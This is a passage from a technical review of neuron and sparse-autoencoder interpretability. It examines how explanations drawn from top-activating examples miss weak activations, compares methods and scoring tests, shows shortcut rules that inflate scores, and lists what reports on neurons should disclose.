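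These successes are modest, as a correlation of 0.377 corresponds to about 14 percent of the variance. In a harder test, Oikarinen and Weng replaced the channel's activations with the predicted ones and measured how much this disturbed the network. On a scale where 0 is no better than always using the average activation and 1 is perfect, the new method scored 0.073 and the best older one scored 0.022. They suspect much of the shortfall comes from neurons that have no simple explanation, although a weak predictor or a poor list of concepts could also be responsible.

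After a one-time half hour to process the images, the method takes about four seconds per neuron on one graphics card. It predicts one number per image and ignores where a concept appears, which makes it less suitable for early layers. It also can't represent a neuron that fires only when two concepts appear together. If dogs and snow each appear independently in 1 percent of images, the best weighted sum of the two explains only about 2 percent of the variance of a neuron that fires only when both are present. Adding "sled dog" to the list of concepts might solve this case, but someone has to think of adding it.

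### Sampling inputs that favour activation

Linear explanations need a list of concepts with names. An alternative is to generate images that activate the neuron more than usual, without pushing any of them to the maximum. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, from May 2026, starts from a distribution p of natural images and looks for the distribution q that solves

minimise KL(q ‖ p) subject to E_q[f(x)] ≥ m

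Here E_q[f(x)] is the average activation of images drawn from q, and m is the average that the researcher wants. KL(q ‖ p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over images drawn from q. It is zero if q equals p and grows as q departs from it. The solution is

q_β(x) = p(x) e^(βf(x)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1 and β is whatever value gives the required average. To see why, take any other distribution q and write out the definitions:

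KL(q ‖ p) − β E_q[f(x)] = KL(q ‖ q_β) − log Z

The right-hand side is smallest when q equals q_β, so any q with at least as high an average activation as q_β is at least as far from p as q_β is.

The three-tent neuron illustrates the effect. Let p be uniform between 0 and 8, the interval that contained the data. The table gives the share of samples from each part of the range.

| β | Average activation | Tent A | Tent B | Flat ground |
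|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 50% | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| 1 | 2.68 | 38% | 60% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 3.31 | 19% | 81% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 3.79 | 1% | 99% | 0% |

The top 75 examples in the dataset all come from B. With β = 1, well over a third of the samples come from A, although the samples' average activation is almost twice the dataset's. As β grows, the samples concentrate near the maximum again. A researcher can compare several values of β to see which kinds of input drop out as it increases.

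A cut-off that keeps every input with an activation above about 1.85 also gives an average of 2.68, and it keeps slightly more of A. But it discards all other inputs, and its divergence from the data is 0.93, compared with 0.56 for β = 1.

The paper samples from q_β with a diffusion model. At each step the model predicts the finished image, and the procedure adjusts the current image in the direction that would raise the activation produced by that prediction. In one series of samples, for a learned feature of the image model DINOv3, the low-activation images contain green, court-like surfaces and line markings, often with no clear ball. As activation rises, a tennis ball appears and the court becomes less consistent. Someone who saw only the strongest images would have called this a tennis-ball feature and missed the courts. The paper presents the series as an illustration and doesn't estimate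 how many features change like this.

One image takes about 96 seconds to generate on a high-end graphics card, twice as long as with MACO, the method with fixed magnitudes. The images depend on the diffusion model as well as the feature. When the researchers replaced their model with one trained only on faces, an automatic measure of image quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48.

This dependence can be severe because errors in p are multiplied by e^(βf(x)), which is largest where activation is highest. Suppose the model of the data for the three-tent neuron mistakenly gave inputs near 9 one ten-thousandth of the density it gives the rest. With β = 2, about 47 percent of the samples would come from tent C, where there are no data. Conversely, if the model gives a kind of image zero probability, sampling will never produce it, whatever the value of β.

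### Reading the weights

A network's weights apply to every input, so in principle they describe weak activations as well as strong ones. Reading them is easiest in a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to reproduce what an MLP block computes, using only a few active features at a time. As Golimblevskaia and colleagues explain, an earlier feature with activation a contributes

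a · (d · e)

to a later feature on the same token. Here d is the direction in which the earlier feature writes and e the direction that the later feature reads. Only a depends on the text. The product d · e is a fixed number that anyone can compute without running the model.

Their method, WeightLens, describes a feature in three steps:

1. Multiply e by the vector that represents each token in the vocabulary. Keep the tokens whose products stand out, at least 4 or 4.5 standard deviations from the average, depending on the model.
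2. Do the same with the directions in which all earlier features write, with a limit of 3 standard deviations. Add the tokens that already describe the features that stand out.
3. Run the model on each candidate token and discard those that don't activate the feature. Merge different forms of the same word.

The method needs no corpus and no language model to write the description, but it does need a trained transcoder. It produced descriptions for 58.8 percent of features in GPT-2, 32.7 percent in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4 percent in Llama-3.2-1B. Most of the other features respond to a token only in certain contexts. The fixed products don't capture this because attention varies with the text, and it determines which earlier tokens contribute.

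Where WeightLens worked, its descriptions predicted what would activate a feature as well as or better than descriptions based on top examples. But features were more likely to respond to things that its descriptions left out. This may be partly because WeightLens keeps only the connections that stand out, much as top examples include only the strongest activations. It can therefore miss cases where many small connections together activate a feature that none of them would activate alone.

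### Changing the activation

So far the evidence has come from what activates a neuron. Changing the activation directly shows what it does to the rest of the network. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, make this visible for image models. They multiply a feature's activation z by a factor γ, which changes the model's internal state h to

h + (γ − 1) z w

where w is the feature's direction. With γ = 1 nothing changes, with γ = 0 the feature disappears, and with larger values it grows. A decoder then turns the altered state back into an image. To avoid unwanted changes elsewhere, they alter only those parts of the image that together account for at least 80 percent of the feature's activation.

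One feature's top examples showed birds with pale tails, many of them in flight, so the feature might have represented tail colour, tail position or flight. When Gu and colleagues increased the feature, the tail turned white and the rest of the bird stayed much the same.

To measure how much such pictures help, they gave GPT-5.6-Terra different kinds of evidence about a feature and asked which of two new photographs would activate the feature more. Random guessing would be right half the time. They tested 1,000 features in each setting. The table shows accuracy for DINOv3 on NABirds, a collection of bird photographs, and on ImageNet.

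| Evidence about the feature | NABirds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Description in words, from top examples | 62.8% | 74.1% |
| Top examples | 66.3% | 74.7% |
| Top examples and altered images | 68.2% | 71.4% |
| Top examples and low-activation images | 73.0% | 76.9% |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8% | 76.2% |

When the other two kinds were already present, the altered images added 1.8 points on birds and subtracted 0.7 on ImageNet. They helped in seven of the eight combinations of two image models and four datasets. Ordinary photographs with low activation helped much more, adding 6.7 points on birds, and are far easier to obtain. But Gu and colleagues chose pairs of photographs with strongly contrasting activations, so the test doesn't show how well any of this evidence predicts activations in the middle of the range.

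The method needs a decoder that can generate an image from the model's internal state, and the decoder's training also affects the image. Control is also imperfect. The change went in the intended direction only 64.4 percent of the time for features of small image patches. It did so 87.0 percent of the time for features of the whole image, which Gu and colleagues steered through combinations of patch features.

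Interventions can also focus on extremes. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. When they fixed it at ten times its highest observed activation, the model claimed to be the bridge. This is good evidence that the feature's direction is related to the bridge, but it reveals little about what the feature does at a tenth of its maximum. Such weak activations are much more common, and they are a hundred times smaller than the value used in the experiment. Small changes around a weak activation would be more informative, but their effects are harder to distinguish from noise.

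### Sparse autoencoder features at lower activations

If each sparse autoencoder feature represented one concept at every level of activation, its top examples would be enough to describe it.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, measured how well a description of one feature held across its activation range. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a one-layer language model and found a feature for Arabic script. Arabic is easy to recognise from its characters, so they could check every token on which the feature was active. Of these tokens, 81 percent were Arabic. The share was 98 percent above an activation of 5, but only 25 percent where the feature was barely active.

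Only 25 percent of the tokens that barely activate the feature are Arabic, so the label "Arabic script" is usually wrong for them. The label is still informative, because Arabic makes up just 0.13 percent of the training text, and such a token is about 190 times as likely to be Arabic as a randomly chosen one. The feature also misses some Arabic, such as the prefix that means "the", which activates another feature instead.

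Templeton and colleagues found the same decline in a much larger model. For each of four features, they had Claude 3 Opus rate how well about 1,000 activating passages fitted the feature's description. Strongly activating passages fitted consistently, and weakly activating ones fitted less well. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature responded weakly to other bridges, monuments and sights in San Francisco. A feature for transport infrastructure also responded weakly to instructions about which holes to pass parts through.

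Both studies chose these features because they were easy to check, so typical features may do worse. However, Templeton and colleagues also rated randomly chosen features and found them significantly more specific than neurons.

Later work also suggests that learned features are easier to interpret than neurons. In a small test in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, GPT-5.4 rated sets of generated images for 100 random neurons and 100 random features of DINOv3. It found a reasonably clear common concept for 74 percent of the features and 28 percent of the neurons. Learned features can still be hard to interpret from their top examples, as with the feature behind the tennis series and the bird feature whose top examples allowed several readings.

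To find the different ways a feature of Gemma-2-2B can be activated, Golimblevskaia and colleagues grouped the texts that activate it by which earlier features and attention heads contributed. They found an average of 1.05 groups per feature in the first layer, 4.5 in layer 7, 2.8 in layer 12 and 2.95 in layer 21. Different groups do not necessarily represent different concepts, because a model may recognise one concept in several ways, and the number of groups depends on the settings of the grouping method. For one feature in layer 12, the active words seemed to have little in common until the researchers isolated the words that had contributed to the activation. These showed that the feature responded to things that the text had already mentioned or that came after words such as "this" or "the former". The top examples contained the right texts, but a reader would have looked at the active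 words instead of the contributing ones.

### Noise or part of the computation

Researchers disagree about whether weak activations need an explanation. Templeton and colleagues expect very weak activations to mean little. They found that setting activations below a threshold to zero can make features more specific without increasing the autoencoder's error much. They also argue that the strongest activations affect the model most.

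In a one-layer model this argument holds almost exactly, because a feature's effect on the output scores is proportional to its activation, apart from a rescaling. Bricken and colleagues add that most of the Arabic feature's total activation comes from Arabic text, although many of its weak activations occur on other text. They acknowledge that they have no conclusive argument for larger models.

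But weak activations can have a larger total effect than strong ones because they are more common. If a feature has an activation of 10 on 100 tokens and of 1 on 10,000 tokens, each strong activation has ten times the effect of a weak one, but the weak activations have ten times the total effect. Oikarinen and Weng's measurements show the same pattern in ResNet-50, subject to the reservations about noise.

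Weak activations can also combine to affect a later unit. Suppose that unit computes ReLU(u − 4), where u is the sum of ten features that each have an activation of 0.5. Its output is 1. Removing any one feature lowers the output to 0.5, and rounding all ten to zero because they seem too weak to matter lowers it to 0. A researcher who did this while tracing how a model reaches an answer would miss the computation, even after explaining every feature.

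Templeton and colleagues suggest several reasons for the decline in specificity, and they differ on whether weak activations are noise. A feature's strength may represent the model's confidence that a concept is present, or the feature may activate weakly for related ideas. In either case the weak activations are part of the computation. The autoencoder may instead have failed to separate two features, which would be a fault of the tool. Overlap between features inside the model would also be noise, but in the model itself. The description may also be slightly wrong, in which case the weak examples may be the best evidence for correcting it, and someone who assumes they are noise will miss the error.

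A direct test would set a feature's weak activations to zero, leave the strong ones unchanged, and measure the change in the model's loss. The autoencoder's error is a poor substitute because a small error in the model's internal state can still change its answer. The test should also remove the weak activations of many features at once, since removing them one feature at a time could miss effects like the one in the ten-feature example.

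The answer matters to anyone who uses a feature as an alarm. Templeton and colleagues describe a feature that responds to errors in computer code. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that it also fires on many things that aren't code errors, so a system that shut down whenever the feature was active would produce too many false alarms. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss some real errors. For this purpose, a table of how often the feature's name is right at each level of activation, like the figures for Arabic script, is more useful than the name itself.

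## Scoring an explanation drawn from top examples

The label "Arabic script" fits nearly all the strong activations of a feature that Bricken and colleagues studied, but only a quarter of its weakest ones. The score of such a label therefore depends on which activations the test includes.

In most tests of explanations, a person or a language model writes an explanation from one set of inputs, usually the top examples. A predictor, also a person or a model, uses the explanation to predict how the neuron responds to other inputs. The researcher compares the predictions with the real activations. In some experiments, the predictor receives the top examples instead of a written explanation.

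### Detection and correlation scores

In a detection test, the predictor says only whether the neuron is active on each input. Recall is the share of active inputs that the predictor calls active, and precision is the share of inputs called active that really are. An explanation that is too narrow lowers recall, and one that is too broad lowers precision. Many researchers use balanced accuracy:

½ (share of active inputs called active + share of inactive inputs called inactive)

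Random guessing gives 50 percent accuracy. In a variant called fuzzing, the researcher marks individual tokens in a passage, and the predictor classifies them as fitting the explanation or not.

Where the predictor gives a number for each input, the usual score is the correlation

r = Σ (aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √( Σ (aᵢ − ā)² · Σ (pᵢ − p̄)² )

Here aᵢ is the activation on input i, pᵢ is the prediction, and ā and p̄ are their averages. Perfect predictions give r = 1, and unrelated ones give r of about 0. As Chen (2026) notes in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, multiplying all predictions by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, leaves r unchanged. The predictions therefore don't need to match the scale of the neuron's activations.

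### Scoring three explanations of one neuron

The three-tent neuron is active on 698 of its 800 data points, 399 under tent A and 299 under tent B. Its top 75 examples all lie under B. A researcher who started from those examples and then looked for the edges of that tent might explain the neuron as "active between 4.5 and 7.5".

Suppose the test consists of the top 75 examples and the 102 inactive inputs. The explanation classifies all of them correctly, so its balanced accuracy is 100 percent. On all 800 inputs, its precision is still 100 percent, but its recall is 299/698, or 43 percent, because it misses everything under A. Its balanced accuracy falls to 71 percent.

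To compute the correlation, count "active" as 1 and "inactive" as 0. For predictions of this kind the formula simplifies to

r = (m₁ − m₀) √(q(1 − q)) / σ

where q is the share of inputs called active, m₁ and m₀ are the mean activations of the inputs called active and inactive, and σ is the standard deviation of all the activations.

1. The explanation calls 299 of 800 inputs active, so q = 0.374 and √(q(1 − q)) = 0.484.
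2. The activations under each tent add up to 600, so m₁ = 600/299 = 2.01 and m₀ = 600/501 = 1.20.
3. The mean activation is 1.5 and the mean squared activation is 3.5, so σ = √(3.5 − 1.5²) = 1.118.
4. The correlation is 0.81 × 0.484 / 1.118 = 0.35.

The table compares this explanation with a narrower one, which covers only the top 75 examples, and with a complete one. The last column is for a test that takes half its inputs from the top 75 and half at random from the data.

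| "Active …" | Recall | Balanced accuracy, all data | Correlation, all data | Correlation, half top examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from 5.63 to 6.37 | 11% | 55% | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| between 4.5 and 7.5 | 43% | 71% | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| between 0 and 4, or 4.5 and 7.5 | 100% | 100% | 0.51 | 0.51 |

All three explanations score 100 percent on top examples against inactive inputs, so that test cannot distinguish them. The complete explanation correctly predicts whether the neuron is active on every input, but its correlation is only 0.51 because "active" covers activations from just above 0 up to 4. The narrowest explanation misses 89 percent of the active inputs but has a higher correlation, because the inputs it does identify have very high activations, which weigh heavily in a correlation.

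Adding top examples to the test also changes which explanation scores higher. The explanation that leaves out tent A scores lower than the complete one on the whole dataset, but higher when half the test inputs are top examples.

Much of the shortfall in the complete explanation's correlation disappears if the explanation includes how strongly the neuron responds. The correlation is 0.97 if the predictor is given that the activation peaks at 2 and 6 and falls steadily to zero at the edges of the two ranges, and if it treats the peaks as equally high. No score on these data can reveal tent C, because none of the inputs lies under it.

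### How well people predict activations from top examples

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) asked people to choose which of two photographs activated a channel of GoogLeNet more strongly. One photograph came from the top of the channel's activation range and the other from the bottom. To guide their choice, participants saw nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, which were either photographs or optimised images made with the method of *Feature Visualization*.

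Chance accuracy was 50 percent, and people who saw no guide images did little better. In the first experiment, with ten participants, accuracy was 82 percent with optimised images and 92 percent with photographs, and correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. In the second, with 23 participants, accuracy was 72 percent with optimised images and 91 percent with photographs. Specialists did no better than lay people, and channels researchers had picked for their clear visualisations were not significantly easier than random ones.

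Accuracy fell when people saw only one strongly activating image as a guide, to about 65 percent for an optimised image and 73 percent for a photograph. A published figure that shows one image per neuron therefore helps readers much less than the 92 percent accuracy suggests.

Photographs may have an unfair advantage when the test also uses photographs. Borowski and colleagues reasonably reply that people mostly want to know how a network handles natural inputs. They also acknowledge that they designed the task to get the best possible performance, and that the result may not hold for less extreme test images.

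A harder task is to predict which part of an image matters. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, made two versions of each strongly activating photograph. They covered a square patch in both, placing it where it lowered the channel's activation most in one version and least in the other. Participants had to choose the version that activated the channel more. The study recruited 323 crowd workers, each of whom saw only one type of guide image, and two of the researchers also took the test.

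Accuracy was 68 percent when people had nine optimised images as a guide, and 66 to 67 percent when the guide was photographs, a mixture of photographs and optimised images, or photographs blurred except for the most important patch. Without any guide, accuracy was 60 percent. That is above the 50 percent expected by chance, presumably because a patch over the main object usually matters more than a patch over the sky. The guide images therefore added only 6 to 8 points to what people could work out from the test images alone. Comparing 68 percent with chance gives 18 points, more than twice the visualizations' real contribution. The two researchers scored a little higher overall but showed much the same pattern.

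In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) returned to the easier task of choosing between two whole photographs. They collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 crowd workers about 767 units in nine image networks. When workers had photographs as a guide and were tested on the most extreme images, they chose correctly around 80 percent of the time for most of the networks. Larger networks and larger training sets did not make units easier to predict.

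They then repeated the test on two of the networks with less extreme images, taken from around the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles of each unit's activations, while keeping the guide images the same. Accuracy dropped sharply at the 99th percentile and kept falling as the images became less extreme. With optimised images as the guide, it was close to chance by the 99th percentile. The units that people predicted best in the easy test were not consistently the ones they predicted best in the harder tests, so an easy test can't be used to identify the neurons whose top examples describe them well.

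The three-tent neuron shows the same pattern. Suppose someone who believes it is active between 4.5 and 7.5 has to choose which of two inputs activates it more, and tosses a coin when the explanation doesn't distinguish them. They are always right when one input is a top example and the other doesn't activate the neuron, but are right about 59 percent of the time when both are random data points.

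Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether the harder test was unfair. It might be if a unit's activations fell into separate groups, because the guide images could then illustrate one kind of behaviour and the test images another. They found a single smooth distribution and concluded that the behaviour was probably similar throughout. That inference is weak, because a unit can respond to different subjects at different activation levels even when the distribution is smooth. Neuron 136 of ResNet-50, for example, responds most strongly to skiing and more weakly to dogs. But if the guide images illustrate only one kind of behaviour, the test is still fair, because that is a limitation of top examples.

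### Scoring against the whole dataset

Many studies use an even easier test. They show people a neuron's top examples with a description and ask whether the two match. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) object in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that this measures only recall. The test doesn't show whether the description fits inputs that activate the neuron more weakly, or whether other inputs that fit the description activate it.

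One proposed method has people label whether the described concept appears in an image, then correlates those labels with the neuron's activations over the whole dataset. Labelling every image three times would cost about $600 per explanation, so people label only a sample. A uniform sample would often contain no image of a rare concept. The method therefore chooses an image more often when the neuron's activation and an automatic estimate of the concept's presence are both far from average, and gives that image less weight in the correlation to compensate. This requires about 30 times fewer labels than uniform sampling for the same accuracy.

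The people who label the images also make mistakes. In a trial with clear concepts such as "lizard", 13 percent of their answers were wrong. If a concept appears in 100 of 10,000 images, a person with that error rate will correctly mark 87 of those 100 and wrongly mark about 1,290 others, so only 6 percent of the marked images will contain the concept. Combining several people's answers with an estimate of how common the concept is reduces the number of labels needed by a further factor of about five. Together the two methods cut the cost of the study from an estimated $108,000 to $720.

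In that study, Oikarinen and Weng's linear explanations, which use the whole activation range, scored best overall on two image networks, ahead of methods in which a language model describes the top examples. This result should be read with some caution because the two studies share authors, and the same model, SigLIP, can supply both the linear explanations and the estimates that guide the sampling.

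### Explanations written and scored by language models

Labelling by people is still too slow for hundreds of thousands of neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) automated the whole process for the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. They gave GPT-4 the text excerpts that most activated a neuron, and it wrote a short explanation. GPT-4 then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token of other excerpts, on a scale from 0 to 10. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

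*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes two tests that were used to score explanations. One used five random excerpts of 64 tokens, and the other used five random excerpts and five of the neuron's top ones. Random excerpts represent ordinary text, but five may contain no activity from a neuron that is rarely active. If a neuron has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being active on each token, independently of the others, five excerpts contain no active token 73 percent of the time, and the correlation between predicted and actual activations is then undefined. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) used the mixed test for this reason in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, but noted that random text would be preferable in a large enough sample.

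According to *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (2024), the mixed test tends to accept explanations that are too broad because it penalises predictions that are too low more than those that are too high. Suppose a neuron responds only to the word "stop" and the explanation is "commands". The top excerpts contain "stop", and a few random excerpts will probably contain no other commands, so the test will probably miss the mistake. EleutherAI makes the same point about random counterexamples in general and suggests taking counterexamples from text that activates similar features.

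That seems to conflict with the three-tent example, where the mixed test favoured explanations that were too narrow. The results differ because random inputs often activate the three-tent neuron but rarely activate a sparse one. For a sparse neuron, the test lacks both the near misses that would show an explanation is too broad and the weaker kinds of input that would show it is too narrow.

In the course notes *Automated Interpretability*, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe the scores of Bills and colleagues as generally quite low, especially in later layers. They call the scores that include top excerpts more encouraging, but these averaged only 0.147 in layer 10. About 1,000 explanations, or a third of one percent, scored at least 0.8. According to OpenAI's summary, such a score means that the explanation accounts for most of the neuron's behaviour at its strongest activations.

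Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested GPT-4's explanations of these neurons more strictly. They checked whether each neuron was active on all text that referred to the concept in its explanation and on no other text. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates.

Predicting a neuron's activations also differs from predicting its effect on the model's output. Bills and colleagues scored the latter with a method that takes more compute. They replaced the neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measured how much the model's output changed. They found that correlation was a reasonable substitute for this score. Feldhus and Kopf add that a high correlation may reflect the predicting model's skill at recognising patterns as much as the quality of the explanation.

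### Scores obtained without an explanation

A predictor can sometimes score well for reasons unrelated to the explanation. In October 2026, Chen looked for simple rules that ignore both the explanation and the text. One such rule relies on the order of excerpts in OpenAI's files, which list each neuron's five top excerpts first. It predicts activity on every token of those five and on no others. In a sample of 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons, this rule scored 0.227, compared with an average correlation of 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions.

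GPT-4 didn't know the order of the excerpts, so it can't have used this rule, and Chen thought of the rule only after seeing the data. But the result shows how much of a mixed test's score depends on telling top excerpts from random ones. Someone who knew only the average activation of each excerpt, and nothing about its individual tokens, would score 0.288. To measure separately how well the predictions distinguish tokens within an excerpt, one can subtract each excerpt's average from both the activations and the predictions, then correlate what remains.

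Chen found another such cue in fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia. Most of the active passages had been cut so that the strongest token was in the middle. The rule "say yes if the middle token is marked" reached a balanced accuracy of 97.9 percent, compared with 83.8 percent for the language models that had read the explanations. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software. If the marks on inactive passages were instead in random places, the rule would score 88 percent. Chen found no sign that the language models relied on the middle token, but only a few passages could have shown it.

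Explanations still carry information in a test without this cue. Chen cut passages at random points and gave Jev, a commercial model, either the right explanation or one from another feature. The average correlation was 0.331 with the right explanation and 0.013 with the wrong one. For Llama-3.1-8B, a freely available model, the figures were 0.194 and 0.019. The comparison with a wrong explanation is easy to add to any automatic test.

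### How far scores depend on the procedure

Even a sound test can give a different score when someone repeats it. In their July 2026 study, van der Ben and colleagues scored the same sparse autoencoder features while changing one part of the procedure at a time. They summarised the results with the intraclass correlation,

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

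where the variance within features is how much one feature's score changes from run to run. An ICC near 1 means that features keep their relative scores when the procedure changes. Near 0, a feature's score in one run says almost nothing about its score in the next. The table gives the results for Pythia-160M. Simulation is the correlation score used by Bills and colleagues, and purity measures how far strong activations are confined to the described concept.

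| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of top examples | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Corpus | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Model that wrote the explanation | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

The draw of examples accounted for 59 percent of the variance in simulation scores, while the type of autoencoder accounted for less than 7 percent. Average scores over all features changed much less between draws than the scores of individual features. For most of the measures, the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict, so a researcher who picks the best-explained features from a single draw is choosing almost at random.

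A low ICC has other possible causes. Some features respond to different things in different corpora, although scores were also unstable between the Pile and C4, which are both general collections of text. The ICC is also low when features hardly differ in quality, because there is little variance between them.

Averaging over several draws helps if there are real differences to find. If the errors in different draws are independent and one draw has an ICC of ρ, the average of k draws has an ICC of

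kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

For detection, with ρ = 0.18, five draws raise the reliability to about 0.52 and fourteen to about 0.75. For simulation, the estimate for one draw is slightly below zero, so the formula gives no reason to expect any number of draws to be enough. Comparing the wording of the explanations can't replace repeated scoring, because van der Ben and colleagues found that explanations stayed similar even when their scores changed a lot.

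### Testing a hypothesis on new inputs

One use of top examples is to suggest hypotheses that the researcher then tests on other inputs. In March 2026, Ji, Hu and colleagues published a method of this kind in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*. It works on image networks as follows:

1. Keep only neurons whose 99th-percentile activation is at least ten times their median, and take the top 20 images for each.
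2. Crop each image to the part that activates the neuron most, and group similar crops together.
3. For each group, choose the two concepts from a fixed list that match the crops best.
4. Generate new images of each concept. Measure how many of them activate the neuron more strongly than 99 percent of the dataset does.
5. Discard concepts for which this share, called the activation rate, is below average.

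For one neuron in ResNet-18, the top images suggested both "curly dense coat" and "small round beards". The activation rate was 98 percent for the coat and 26 percent for the beards, so the method rejected the beards as an explanation. Across neurons in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, the activation rate averaged 86 percent, compared with 58 percent for the best earlier method.

Part of this gain comes from how the average is computed, since discarding concepts that score below average raises it whatever the quality of the method. Without the verification step the figure was 73 percent, so that step accounts for nearly half of the 28-point improvement. Testing the remaining concepts on a fresh set of generated images would show how much of the improvement is real.

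The activation rate also covers only the top of the range. In the three-tent neuron's data, one percent of the inputs have an activation of about 3.9 or more. Tent A never rises above 3, so the hypothesis "values near 2" would fail even though A accounts for half of the neuron's total activation. Confirming it would require comparing the activations of inputs near 2 with those of inactive inputs.

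### Why top examples are still worth using

Recording top examples for all neurons takes one pass over a dataset, while Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that a human test of every unit in GoogLeNet would cost about $25,000. Top examples are also informative. With photographs alone, people could pick which of two extreme images activated a unit more strongly 92 percent of the time. Atkinson and Feucht report that in the experiments of Bills and colleagues, GPT-4 wrote better explanations from strongly activating text than from random text.

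Top examples are most useful when a researcher then looks for exceptions. OpenAI reports that explanation scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanation using the neuron's activations on them. Someone who suspected that the three-tent neuron responds only to values near 6 would need only one counterexample, x = 2, to find the mistake.

Researchers disagree about which units suit this approach best. A supplement to *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), a later version of the crowdsourcing study by Oikarinen and colleagues, suggests that top examples may describe sparse autoencoder features better than neurons, because each feature is more likely to have a single meaning. Golimblevskaia and colleagues consider top examples especially sensible for neurons, whose weaker activations are often noisy, and prefer to sample the whole activation range for features.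 Testing an explanation on inputs from the whole range would show whether the approach works for a particular unit.

### What a report on a neuron should disclose

Besides details of the corpus and the examples, van der Ben and colleagues ask researchers to name the model that wrote the explanation and to give at least one measure of stability. The other experiments suggest a longer list:

- **The activation.** Say which unit it is, and how many values per image or passage became one number.
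- **The source of the examples.** Name the corpus and its size, since the same BERT neuron appeared to mean different things in different corpora. For optimised inputs, give the starting points, the constraints and the number of runs.
- **The explanation.** Give its exact wording, who or what wrote it, and whether anyone revised it after seeing a score.
- **The test inputs.** State how many were top examples, random inputs, weakly activating inputs and near misses. Make sure that none of them also helped to write the explanation. In one version of EleutherAI's software, Chen found that 10 of the 50 test examples for each feature had done so.
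- **Precision and recall.** Report them separately, along with the threshold for calling an input active, and give results for several levels of activation.
- **Comparison scores.** Include the score with no explanation, the score with another neuron's explanation, and the best score from a simple rule that ignores the explanation.
- **Variation.** Repeat the test with new examples and give the spread for individual neurons as well as the average.
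- **Omissions.** Say how many neurons or explanations were left out before averaging, and why.
- **Stronger inputs.** Mention any known input outside the dataset that activates the neuron more than the top examples do, even if the explanation is meant to cover only ordinary data.
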